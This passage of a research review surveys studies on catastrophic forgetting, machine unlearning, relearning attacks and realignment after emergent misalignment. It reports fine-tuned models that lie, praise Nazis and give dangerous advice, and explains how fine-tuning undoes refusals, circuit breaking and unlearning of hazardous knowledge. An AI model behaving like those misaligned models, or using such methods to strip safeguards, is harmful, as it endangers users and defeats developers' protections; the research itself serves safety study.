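*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary benchmarks similarly miss some changes in behaviour. It sorts 52 measures into what a model can do, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. The second group, which includes refusals, hedging and answer length, is close to what this report calls a disposition. After further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge benchmark and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its score for multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% and its verbosity by 4.3%.

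Across seven models, SFT on instructions caused the most drift. DPO caused less, and it partly reversed the losses when it followed SFT. But all seven models had already gone through post-training, so some of the defaults they lost came from post-training rather than pretraining. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that shorter answers aren't necessarily a loss.

### Larger models and forgetting

Widely cited work by Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that larger pretrained models are more resistant to forgetting. Newer measurements mostly agree. In Bethune and colleagues' formula, forgetting falls steeply as model size increases, though their larger models had also seen more pretraining text. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, but only marginally less after further pretraining on a specialised subject.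 Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation with size in models from 4 to 80 billion parameters. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites an earlier result in which longer training removed the advantage of larger models.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute forgetting to a lack of spare capacity. They cite estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. When they trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter had room for both languages. When models of different sizes started from the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

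The capacity explanation is convincing for models this full, but it is unclear whether it applies to most chat models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on at most about 840 tokens per parameter, but Marek and colleagues mention some released models trained on up to 60,000.

A model that forgets less isn't necessarily harder to change. Marek and colleagues trained all their models to the same loss on the new data, so the larger models had learned as much as the smaller ones while keeping more of the old behaviour. Hernandez and colleagues' formula even suggests that larger models are easier to teach. In it, a model ten times as large gets about as much from a fine-tuning set as the smaller one would from a set roughly 100 times the size. A large model could therefore learn to correct mistaken users from fewer examples and also keep more of its unrelated habits. This would fit Graf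 and colleagues' finding that the same SFT removed more of a planted brand preference from larger models.

In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, small, heavily trained models resisted change, but only when a strong penalty prevented them from forgetting. Some of them never reached the target loss on Spanish under that penalty, while every model reached it under a weak one.

### When more pretraining makes a model more fragile

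*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence against the counting model, in which every additional token of pretraining makes old behaviour harder to displace. The researchers took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and gave each the same instruction tuning. Before tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% lower on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

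Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger model may not have been trained long enough to show the problem.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. They conclude that pretraining makes weights progressively more sensitive to any change, and that beyond some point this sensitivity outweighs the improvement in the pretrained model.

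They can prove a version of this for a simple network with two linear layers, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Each new feature improves predictions but also gives the noise something more to damage. Learning the nth feature makes the noisy network worse once

σₙ < 2dγ²

where σₙ is the strength of that feature, d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. Later features are weaker, so a long enough pretraining run can eventually cross this line.

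Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the forgetting to the learning rate. They measured sharpness, or how much a model's predictions change when its weights change slightly. In theory, training at a learning rate η limits sharpness to about 2/η, so sharpness can rise when developers lower the rate towards the end of pretraining. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, is a good test because its developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and then reduced it. Sharpness and forgetting both jumped when the rate fell, although the number of tokens had been growing throughout.

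Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved the causal link, and learning-rate decay may be only part of the explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those with more pretraining were still more sensitive. However, a longer run on such a schedule also spends more steps at low rates, so the effect of more pretraining is hard to separate from the effect of low learning rates.

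The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects forgetting. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates caused more forgetting and moved the internal representations further from the original model's. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' distinction between fast suppression and slow drift in the representations, because a lower rate allows less drift by the time the model has learned the new behaviour.

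Neither group tested a disposition, so the results don't show that longer pretraining makes dispositions easier to override, but they are reason not to assume it makes them harder to override. A heavily pretrained model may begin with a stronger preference and still lose it in fewer steps, because each step changes the model more. This growing sensitivity might also account for some of the evidence for elasticity. Ji and colleagues found that later checkpoints of TinyLlama lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster, which they attributed to a stronger pull towards pretraining, but more sensitive weights would produce the same result without that pull.

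### Replay without the original data

Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have its pretraining data, but Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model can be used instead. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the start-of-text marker, and it produced what looked like ordinary pretraining documents, including the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with a penalty on the KL divergence between its old and new predictions on these documents. This almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

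When Marek and colleagues trained Llama on replay text from Olmo 3's corpus in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did without replay, possibly because it was learning a second new kind of text. The same text worked well with the KL penalty. In another test, a model learned less and forgot more with low-rank fine-tuning than with full fine-tuning, so limiting the number of trainable weights is not a reliable way to protect old behaviour.

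The documents themselves are evidence about suppression. Llama had completed its developers' full post-training, but it still wrote like a pretrained model without the chat format. Post-training had evidently changed how the model behaves in conversation and left much of its other behaviour in place.

Replay can also help a model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target subject. Mixing general web text into fine-tuning had the same effect as using up to 1.87 times as much target data. Replay helped most when pretraining included no target data, and in one test it stopped helping once three quarters of the target data had been moved into pretraining. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised success at navigating websites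 by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

This is mostly good for someone trying to override a disposition, because replay seems to preserve behaviour the new data doesn't address without interfering with what the model learns from that data. But if the replayed text shows the unwanted behaviour, the penalty may also make that behaviour harder to change. None of these experiments tested for this.

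### Showing the data early

A developer can also try to make fine-tuned behaviour last by including some of the fine-tuning data in pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music or on following instructions, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included up to one full pass of the post-training data.

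In the music experiments, early exposure made almost no difference right after post-training, because every model trained until it stopped improving. But after the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had kept more of what they knew about music. This general advantage appeared in all four combinations of subjects and in models with a billion parameters. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusals, where models that looked alike after SFT later changed by different amounts.

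Some of this could come from training on the music data more often. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every model trained on the music data exactly once, with a different split between pretraining and post-training. Keeping all of it for post-training gave the best score at first, but moving some into pretraining gave better retention in the end.

They again explain this with a network of two linear layers. If pretraining left a feature at zero, this network can't develop it in post-training. It has to adapt features that it also uses for other things, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites them. Early exposure gives the new behaviour its own features, which unrelated training doesn't change. If the feature has strength b in the post-training data and that data makes up a share a of pretraining, its strength in the mix is a × b, so a small share is enough if the feature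 is strong.

Other work on early exposure has measured performance, not durability. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialist data as early in training as possible, and reports that developers who rely on fine-tuning alone need a larger model to do equally well. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, moving some of the target data earlier helped with mathematics and instructions but not code. Instruction following is the closest thing to a disposition in these studies, and Feng and colleagues measured it only by how well a model predicts example answers.

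### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained some copies with SFT and others with RL, using dozens of settings for each method. Among models with the same score on the new task, those trained with RL had kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while those trained with SFT had lost a good deal. The RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

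Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence. This accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the Qwen experiments, and 96% in a small image-recognition task where they could run every method to completion. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

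The image task also shows why RL changes the network less than SFT does. The network must classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and it can answer with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, shown an 8, it starts with a 50% probability of answering 8, 10% of answering 4, and 40% of answering with some odd digit. RL rewards both even answers, so in the ideal case it removes the odd ones and keeps the even ones in proportion, at 83% and 17%. The KL divergence of this result from the starting distribution is −ln 0.6, or 0.51, the smallest possible for a network that is always right. If the SFT label is always 4, the trained network is just as accurate, but its divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.3.

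RL has this property because it trains on answers that the model already tends to give. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a simple form of RL that uses only correct answers, and it did as well as the full version. A method that also used wrong answers, but took its examples from outside the model, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. SFT could match RL when its examples came from a model already trained with RL, and it caused even less forgetting than RL when its labels were chosen to minimise the divergence.

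A developer who wants to change one behaviour and keep the rest therefore has good reason to train on answers close to the model's own, whatever the training method. But RL should also tend to preserve any unwanted disposition that the reward doesn't affect. This may partly explain why Google DeepMind found so little difference between Gemini models with and without the stages after SFT. This is a guess, because Shenfeld and colleagues' benchmarks mostly cover knowledge and skills. The closest to a test of disposition is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

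## Unlearning and relearning of knowledge

In machine unlearning, researchers train a finished model until it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, such as a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted novel or facts that could help someone make a weapon. Ideally, the model then behaves as if its training data had never contained that material. A model that has only stopped mentioning the knowledge doesn't meet this goal, so unlearning research includes some of the most direct measurements of the difference between suppressing knowledge and erasing it.

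### The relearning test

Unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making its text less probable, and trains normally on the retain set. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the network's internal activity on forget-set text towards a random pattern and keeps its activity on other text steady. Either method can lower a model's score on questions about the forget set to near chance.

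After unlearning, a model can score low on a test of the knowledge whether the knowledge has left its weights or is only suppressed. To find out which, researchers train the model further and compare how much data it needs to recover the knowledge with how much a model that never had it would need to learn it. If the unlearned model needs much less data, unlearning mostly suppressed the knowledge.

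Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of information. Suppose the World Health Organization dated from 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning fully removes the date, the final weights should be no different in that case, apart from random variation in training. Formally,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

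To estimate this, Deeb and Roger took five groups of 157 facts, chosen so that knowing some gives little help in guessing the rest. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four of them (628 facts), and tested it on the fifth. The retraining data contained none of the test answers, so any recovery had to draw on information still in the weights.

Retraining restored almost all the pretrained knowledge that the models had seemed to unlearn. The tests covered dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and hazardous subjects. Accuracy returned to at least 88% of the original model's, whether the researchers had used gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers for the unlearning. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. A model that scored 53% where the original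 scored 60% would have recovered 88% of the original accuracy but only 80% of the accuracy above chance. Even so, most of the knowledge had remained in the weights after unlearning.

The test also detected knowledge that the researchers knew was still there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

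Facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning were easier to remove. When the model learned invented birthdays through fine-tuning of all its layers and then unlearned them, recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, not far above guessing, but remained high for RMU. This result comes from only one dataset, but it is a reason to distrust claims of durable unlearning that are based on facts the researchers had just taught the model.

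### Relearning costs in tokens

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning with keeping the knowledge out in the first place. They trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which about 137 million (3.7%) came from biology articles. One model trained on all the data and then had biology unlearned with RMU. A second trained without the biology articles, and a third also without those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. In a fourth, the researchers confined biology knowledge to a small part of the network and deleted that part after training. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

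| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used | As a share of the biology in the full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million | About 10% |
| Biology filtered out | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| Biology localised, then deleted | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

The unlearned model needed about a seventh as much data as the models trained on the least biology, so RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The filtered models are the control. They still contain some knowledge of biology, since other articles mention it, but they are much closer to a model that never had the knowledge.

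Shilov and colleagues trained the localised model with selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only these reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the network ran with the reserved parts switched off, so that it learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

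The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved parts specialise, unlabelled text on the subject tends to update them too. In a similar experiment with English and Spanish stories, a model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens kept only as much Spanish after the deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. On Wikipedia, the method needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. A slightly weaker model might relearn more slowly for reasons unrelated to biology, so Shilov and colleagues compared the localised model with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss. In the later stages of relearning, the localised model progressed like the model with only biology filtered out.

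These results all come from small models, and prediction loss was the only measure of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, the same scale that Tice and colleagues used. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, about 8% of pretraining documents. They tested the models' knowledge using benchmark questions on related facts that are harmless in themselves.

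O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier work had consistently undone post-training safeguards within several hundred steps. However, they trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full benchmark, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They used stricter subsets of the questions to remove such shortcuts, but a stronger unfiltered model would have made the gap between it and the filtered models wider.

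O'Brien and colleagues found an even clearer contrast with unrelated data. Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a network's activity on hazardous text, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. When a model recovers missing facts after training on text that doesn't contain them, that is strong evidence that the facts had been suppressed.

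The filtered models lacked the facts but could still answer well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking impaired this ability. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with false biology late in pretraining, expecting this to protect the model further, but they found no convincing benefit over filtering, and some models' scores went up.

### Suppression during pretraining

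A model pretrained on filtered data lacks knowledge of the removed subject but can still learn it at a normal speed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to slow that learning. They scored the documents in an educational web corpus for medical content, removed the highest-scoring ones, up to 20% of all tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made that text less probable. They then measured how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as a model pretrained on the whole corpus.

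| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

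With suppression, the largest model needed more than five times as much training to relearn the material as the smallest. With filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly less than the smallest, which further widened the ratio between the two conditions. General performance barely fell, and performance in medicine fell much more than in biology, the closest subject that the researchers wanted to keep. They pretrained each model only once and used gentler suppression on the largest model to limit side effects.

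Each model was pretrained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw nine times as much text as the smallest. Relative to that text, however, the amount of fine-tuning data needed to undo suppression fell with model size, from about 0.017% to 0.010%. Every model reached the target with very little fine-tuning data.

The baselines also needed hundreds of times less fine-tuning to catch up than those of Shilov and colleagues, probably because the target was different. Shilov and colleagues' ordinary model had trained on the kind of biology articles they tested, so catching up meant learning much of the same content. Glarou and Jaggi's comparison model had trained on educational web pages, and another model might match its predictions on medical papers mostly by picking up their style. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the fastest learning rate and schedule for each model. On medical exam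 questions, which depend more on knowledge, the suppressed models stayed behind the filtered ones throughout a longer run, but by the end they were no further behind than models whose pretraining data had individual medical words filtered out.

A suppressed model learned medicine more slowly than a filtered one, so slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge was erased. The same was true in Luo and colleagues' work on an artificial grammar.

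The loss before relearning is also a poor guide to how much relearning a model needs. Glarou and Jaggi compared 224-million-parameter models in which pretraining and suppression either shared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients or kept separate ones. Suppression raised the loss on medical papers by 25 with shared averages and by 8 with separate ones. Yet the model with shared averages needed only 2.5 times as much relearning as a filtered model, while the one with separate averages needed 3.4 times as much. Across these experiments, nearly all the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

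### Relearning from harmless data

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic, meaning the model also loses what it should keep. In one experiment, they applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using only gradient ascent. They then briefly fine-tuned it on the forgotten data. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

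| Learning rate in unlearning | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after unlearning | Retain set after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

All three models looked ruined before relearning, but the two trained at lower learning rates recovered completely. Even before relearning, a measure of how far internal activity had moved from the original averaged about 10 and 12 for those two models and 133 for the one trained at the highest rate. This fits the account of Luo and colleagues, in which higher learning rates bring models much closer to erasing their representations. However, the one irreversible case here was a model that had lost nearly everything.

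Developers want the forgetting to be permanent and limited to the target. Xu and colleagues never saw this in their main experiments, where fine-tuning on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance. They came closest with a method that updates only the most influential weights. The method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on the retain set fell by 14 points. The test also didn't include fine-tuning on the forgotten data, which generally restores knowledge fastest, so the forgetting may be less permanent than the result suggests.

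Harmless fine-tuning data can restore unlearned knowledge, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar topic helps less than results on the BLUR benchmark had suggested. BLUR's datasets differed in size and so gave the models different amounts of training. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues equalised the number of steps and took the best result from each run, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored the knowledge about as well as text about Harry Potter did.

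They propose that shared sentence structure matters more. To test this, they took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They then tested it with questions about the forgotten authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and included their names. Another used the same wording as the test questions, but for different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while the second restored them within a few updates.

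The answers to be forgotten all began with nearly the same phrase, and unlearning lowered the probability of that phrase more than that of the names. Relearning on other answers with the same opening therefore restored the phrase, and the names came back with it. When Yoon and colleagues varied the wording of the forget set, unlearning acted on the names more directly. After 50 steps of this unlearning, relearning didn't bring the names back, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge.

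This effect is unusually strong with the invented authors because real knowledge seldom appears in such uniform sentences. The model also learned about these authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned that way are easier to remove. Structure is a less convincing explanation for the BLUR results, since the similarity scores of its datasets differ very little. Still, the experiment shows that training on data about other topics can restore suppressed knowledge, so screening fine-tuning data by topic gives only limited protection.

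Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a more general reason for quick recovery. They split the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into directions, ordered by how much the activity varies along each. Unlearning mainly changed the few directions with the most variation, which many different texts share. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these directions and much less along the others. In a simplified model of training, they derive

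share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

If this is right, unlearning should last longer when it changes the directions with less variation. Xiao and colleagues tested this on questions about computer security, using Deeb and Roger's split of the facts. The original model scored 57.6%. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 27.3%, but retraining raised it back to 55.8%. When they changed the loss to target the minor directions, retraining still raised the score to 52.0%. Also using an existing technique that removes the dominant directions from each update kept the score after retraining to 31.6%.

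### A method that resists relearning

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim of durable unlearning. Its method, JensUn, trains a model to answer questions from the forget set with "No idea" while keeping its predictions on the retain set unchanged. Both training objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. While the refusal is still very improbable, this loss pushes the model towards it only weakly, so training can continue for longer without damaging the model.

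The forget set had 100 questions on five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. As a strict test of forgetting, Singh and colleagues asked each question in many wordings and counted a fact as remembered if the model answered any of them correctly. Before unlearning, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters remembered 76% of the facts. The table shows the share it remembered after 400 steps of unlearning and again after further fine-tuning.

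| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated data | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

JensUn's last figure was 23% instead of 3% with only 200 steps of unlearning, so the length of unlearning mattered a good deal. In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on the other three. The model recalled 5% of those facts after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

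This is good evidence that the unlearning lasts through retraining for a small set of facts in models of up to 8 billion parameters. It doesn't establish that the facts were erased, because a model could keep them and still refuse to state them. JensUn also hasn't been tested against every kind of retraining. Deeb and Roger recovered knowledge after a different unlearning method, which was meant to resist fine-tuning, by searching widely over learning rates and training lengths. A similar search on JensUn by an independent group would make the result more convincing.

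### How far facts resemble dispositions

A model that no longer stores a stranger's year of birth can relearn it only from data that contains it. A year picked at random from a century carries about 6.6 bits of information, so 628 such years carry more than 4,000 bits. Changing a disposition may take hardly any new information. Most language models can already both agree with a mistaken user and correct one, so fine-tuning may only need to reweight these behaviours.

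The relearning test is harder to interpret for dispositions than for facts. Deeb and Roger could retrain on some facts and test on others because the facts were independent. But examples of agreement about geography could teach a model to agree about medicine even if it had never had the habit. The test therefore requires a control model that never had the disposition but is otherwise identical, which is difficult to arrange outside a planned pretraining experiment.

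Filtering may also protect less against an unwanted disposition than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted hundreds of millions of tokens of training on the missing subject. Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI out of the training data for models of the same size, but narrow fine-tuning on harmful advice still made those models broadly misaligned. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but the results fit the idea that a model can assemble a bad character from whatever it knows about people, but not a missing fact. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and abilities, so removing specific knowledge can't reliably change them.

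The results on facts do apply directly to dispositions in one respect. A model that still holds a fact but no longer states it has acquired a tendency to withhold, and six passes over 628 examples were enough to reverse that tendency for facts that were not in the examples. Because the tendency came from unlearning and not from pretraining, its weakness is better evidence of how long an override lasts than of how hard one is to achieve. Such tendencies are also not all equally weak. Training on general Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, while Tice and colleagues' models kept nearly the same rates of misaligned choices through 728 million tokens of unrelated training.

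## Reversing fine-tuned behaviour with examples, preferences and rewards

Experiments on reversing a behaviour usually have three stages. Researchers fine-tune a model to do something unwanted, train the behaviour out, and then train the model further to see whether the behaviour returns. They know exactly how the behaviour was introduced, and repeating the sequence takes far less compute than a pretraining run. But the behaviour is often a recent addition to a model that behaved well before. If a few hundred examples remove it, they may only have restored the model's earlier behaviour, which could be much easier than overriding a disposition from pretraining.

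The first stage can be closer to an override than the second, because it displaces behaviour that developers trained into the model. Researchers found in 2023 that a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts. Qi and colleagues later proposed that this happens because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on that idea. If safety training works this way, a model refuses because its answer opens with a refusal. Once fine-tuning changes the opening, the model may continue much as it would have before safety training.

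### Emergent misalignment and realignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it tended to be more severe in larger ones. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Other groups have produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by training them on bad advice, so the type of data probably matters too.

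Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported the fastest reversal in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. That is 140 examples (the paper gives 120), or about a fortieth of the number that had caused the misalignment. Correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

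On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but after 180 steps some were still more common than in the original model. The model trained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data on the same subject as the first round of training reverses that training more fully, while data on another subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading.

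They also looked for a cause inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many separate features. One feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This is good evidence for the persona selection model described earlier, which would also explain the quick recovery, because the helpful assistant was already a very probable character before the fine-tuning on insecure code.

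When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the same feature became substantially more active, although the misalignment score on the behavioural test was still zero. A low score after realignment is therefore weak evidence that the model has fully returned to its earlier state.

### The effect of answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether realignment is so quick. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Each of the 6,000 questions in their data had one risky and one safe answer. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice didn't bring the misalignment back.

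They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. They report that the rapid realignment largely disappeared when they made the lengths similar. With matched lengths, risky advice could misalign the model a second time, but their description of the same run still mentions realignment soon after the change in training data. The control therefore casts more doubt on how long realignment lasts than on how quickly it happens.

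Length could matter in at least two ways. Long answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples provide more training data than 40 short ones. The model might also learn to write long answers, which it had seen only with good advice, and so avoid the short style in which it had learned to be reckless. Rao and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They tested one model, mostly on one dataset, with eight evaluation questions.

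### Which corrective data works

An experiment with better control of length comes from Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*. The starting point was a Qwen model of the same size, trained on an equal mix of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, with 6,849 examples of each. It gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of the test questions, averaged over three training runs. Epifano then trained it for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples of one of three kinds:

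| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Corrected answers to the original medical prompts | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical prompts | 2.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |

A second model wrote the corrections and was told to keep them within 25% of the original answers' length, and the chat answers had a similar range of lengths. A change in length is therefore unlikely to explain the repair. But 1,712 examples is over ten times as many as Wang and colleagues used, so the result doesn't show that a hundred or so would be enough.

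Training on ordinary chat halved the misalignment rate, although the same kind of chat had made up half of the original training data, so part of the recovery evidently comes from continuing to train without the bad examples. The rest needed answers closer to the problem, but these didn't have to be corrected answers to the prompts that had caused it.

Correcting examples before the first round of training also worked better than deleting them, as Google DeepMind found with traits of Gemini. Deleting a quarter of the bad medical answers lowered misalignment from 28.5% to 26.8%, while correcting the same answers lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half of the bad answers lowered it to 26.3%, and correcting that half lowered it to 14.1%. In a separate test with prompts on unrelated subjects, telling the model that wrote the replacements to be especially careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference.

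In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task. For example, a model trained to be a harmful medical tutor was also more likely to be a harmful finance tutor. Realignment depended much less on whether the training data matched the prompts, and good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought the average misalignment rate close to zero.

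We would expect this asymmetry if realignment returns a model to its prior, because the bad data has to establish a new behaviour, while many kinds of good data can restore the old one. Low-rank training makes this especially easy. In Rao and Epifano's experiments, training changed only a low-rank addition to the weights, so cancelling that addition would restore the original model exactly. A disposition from pretraining can't be removed this way because it is built into the full set of weights.

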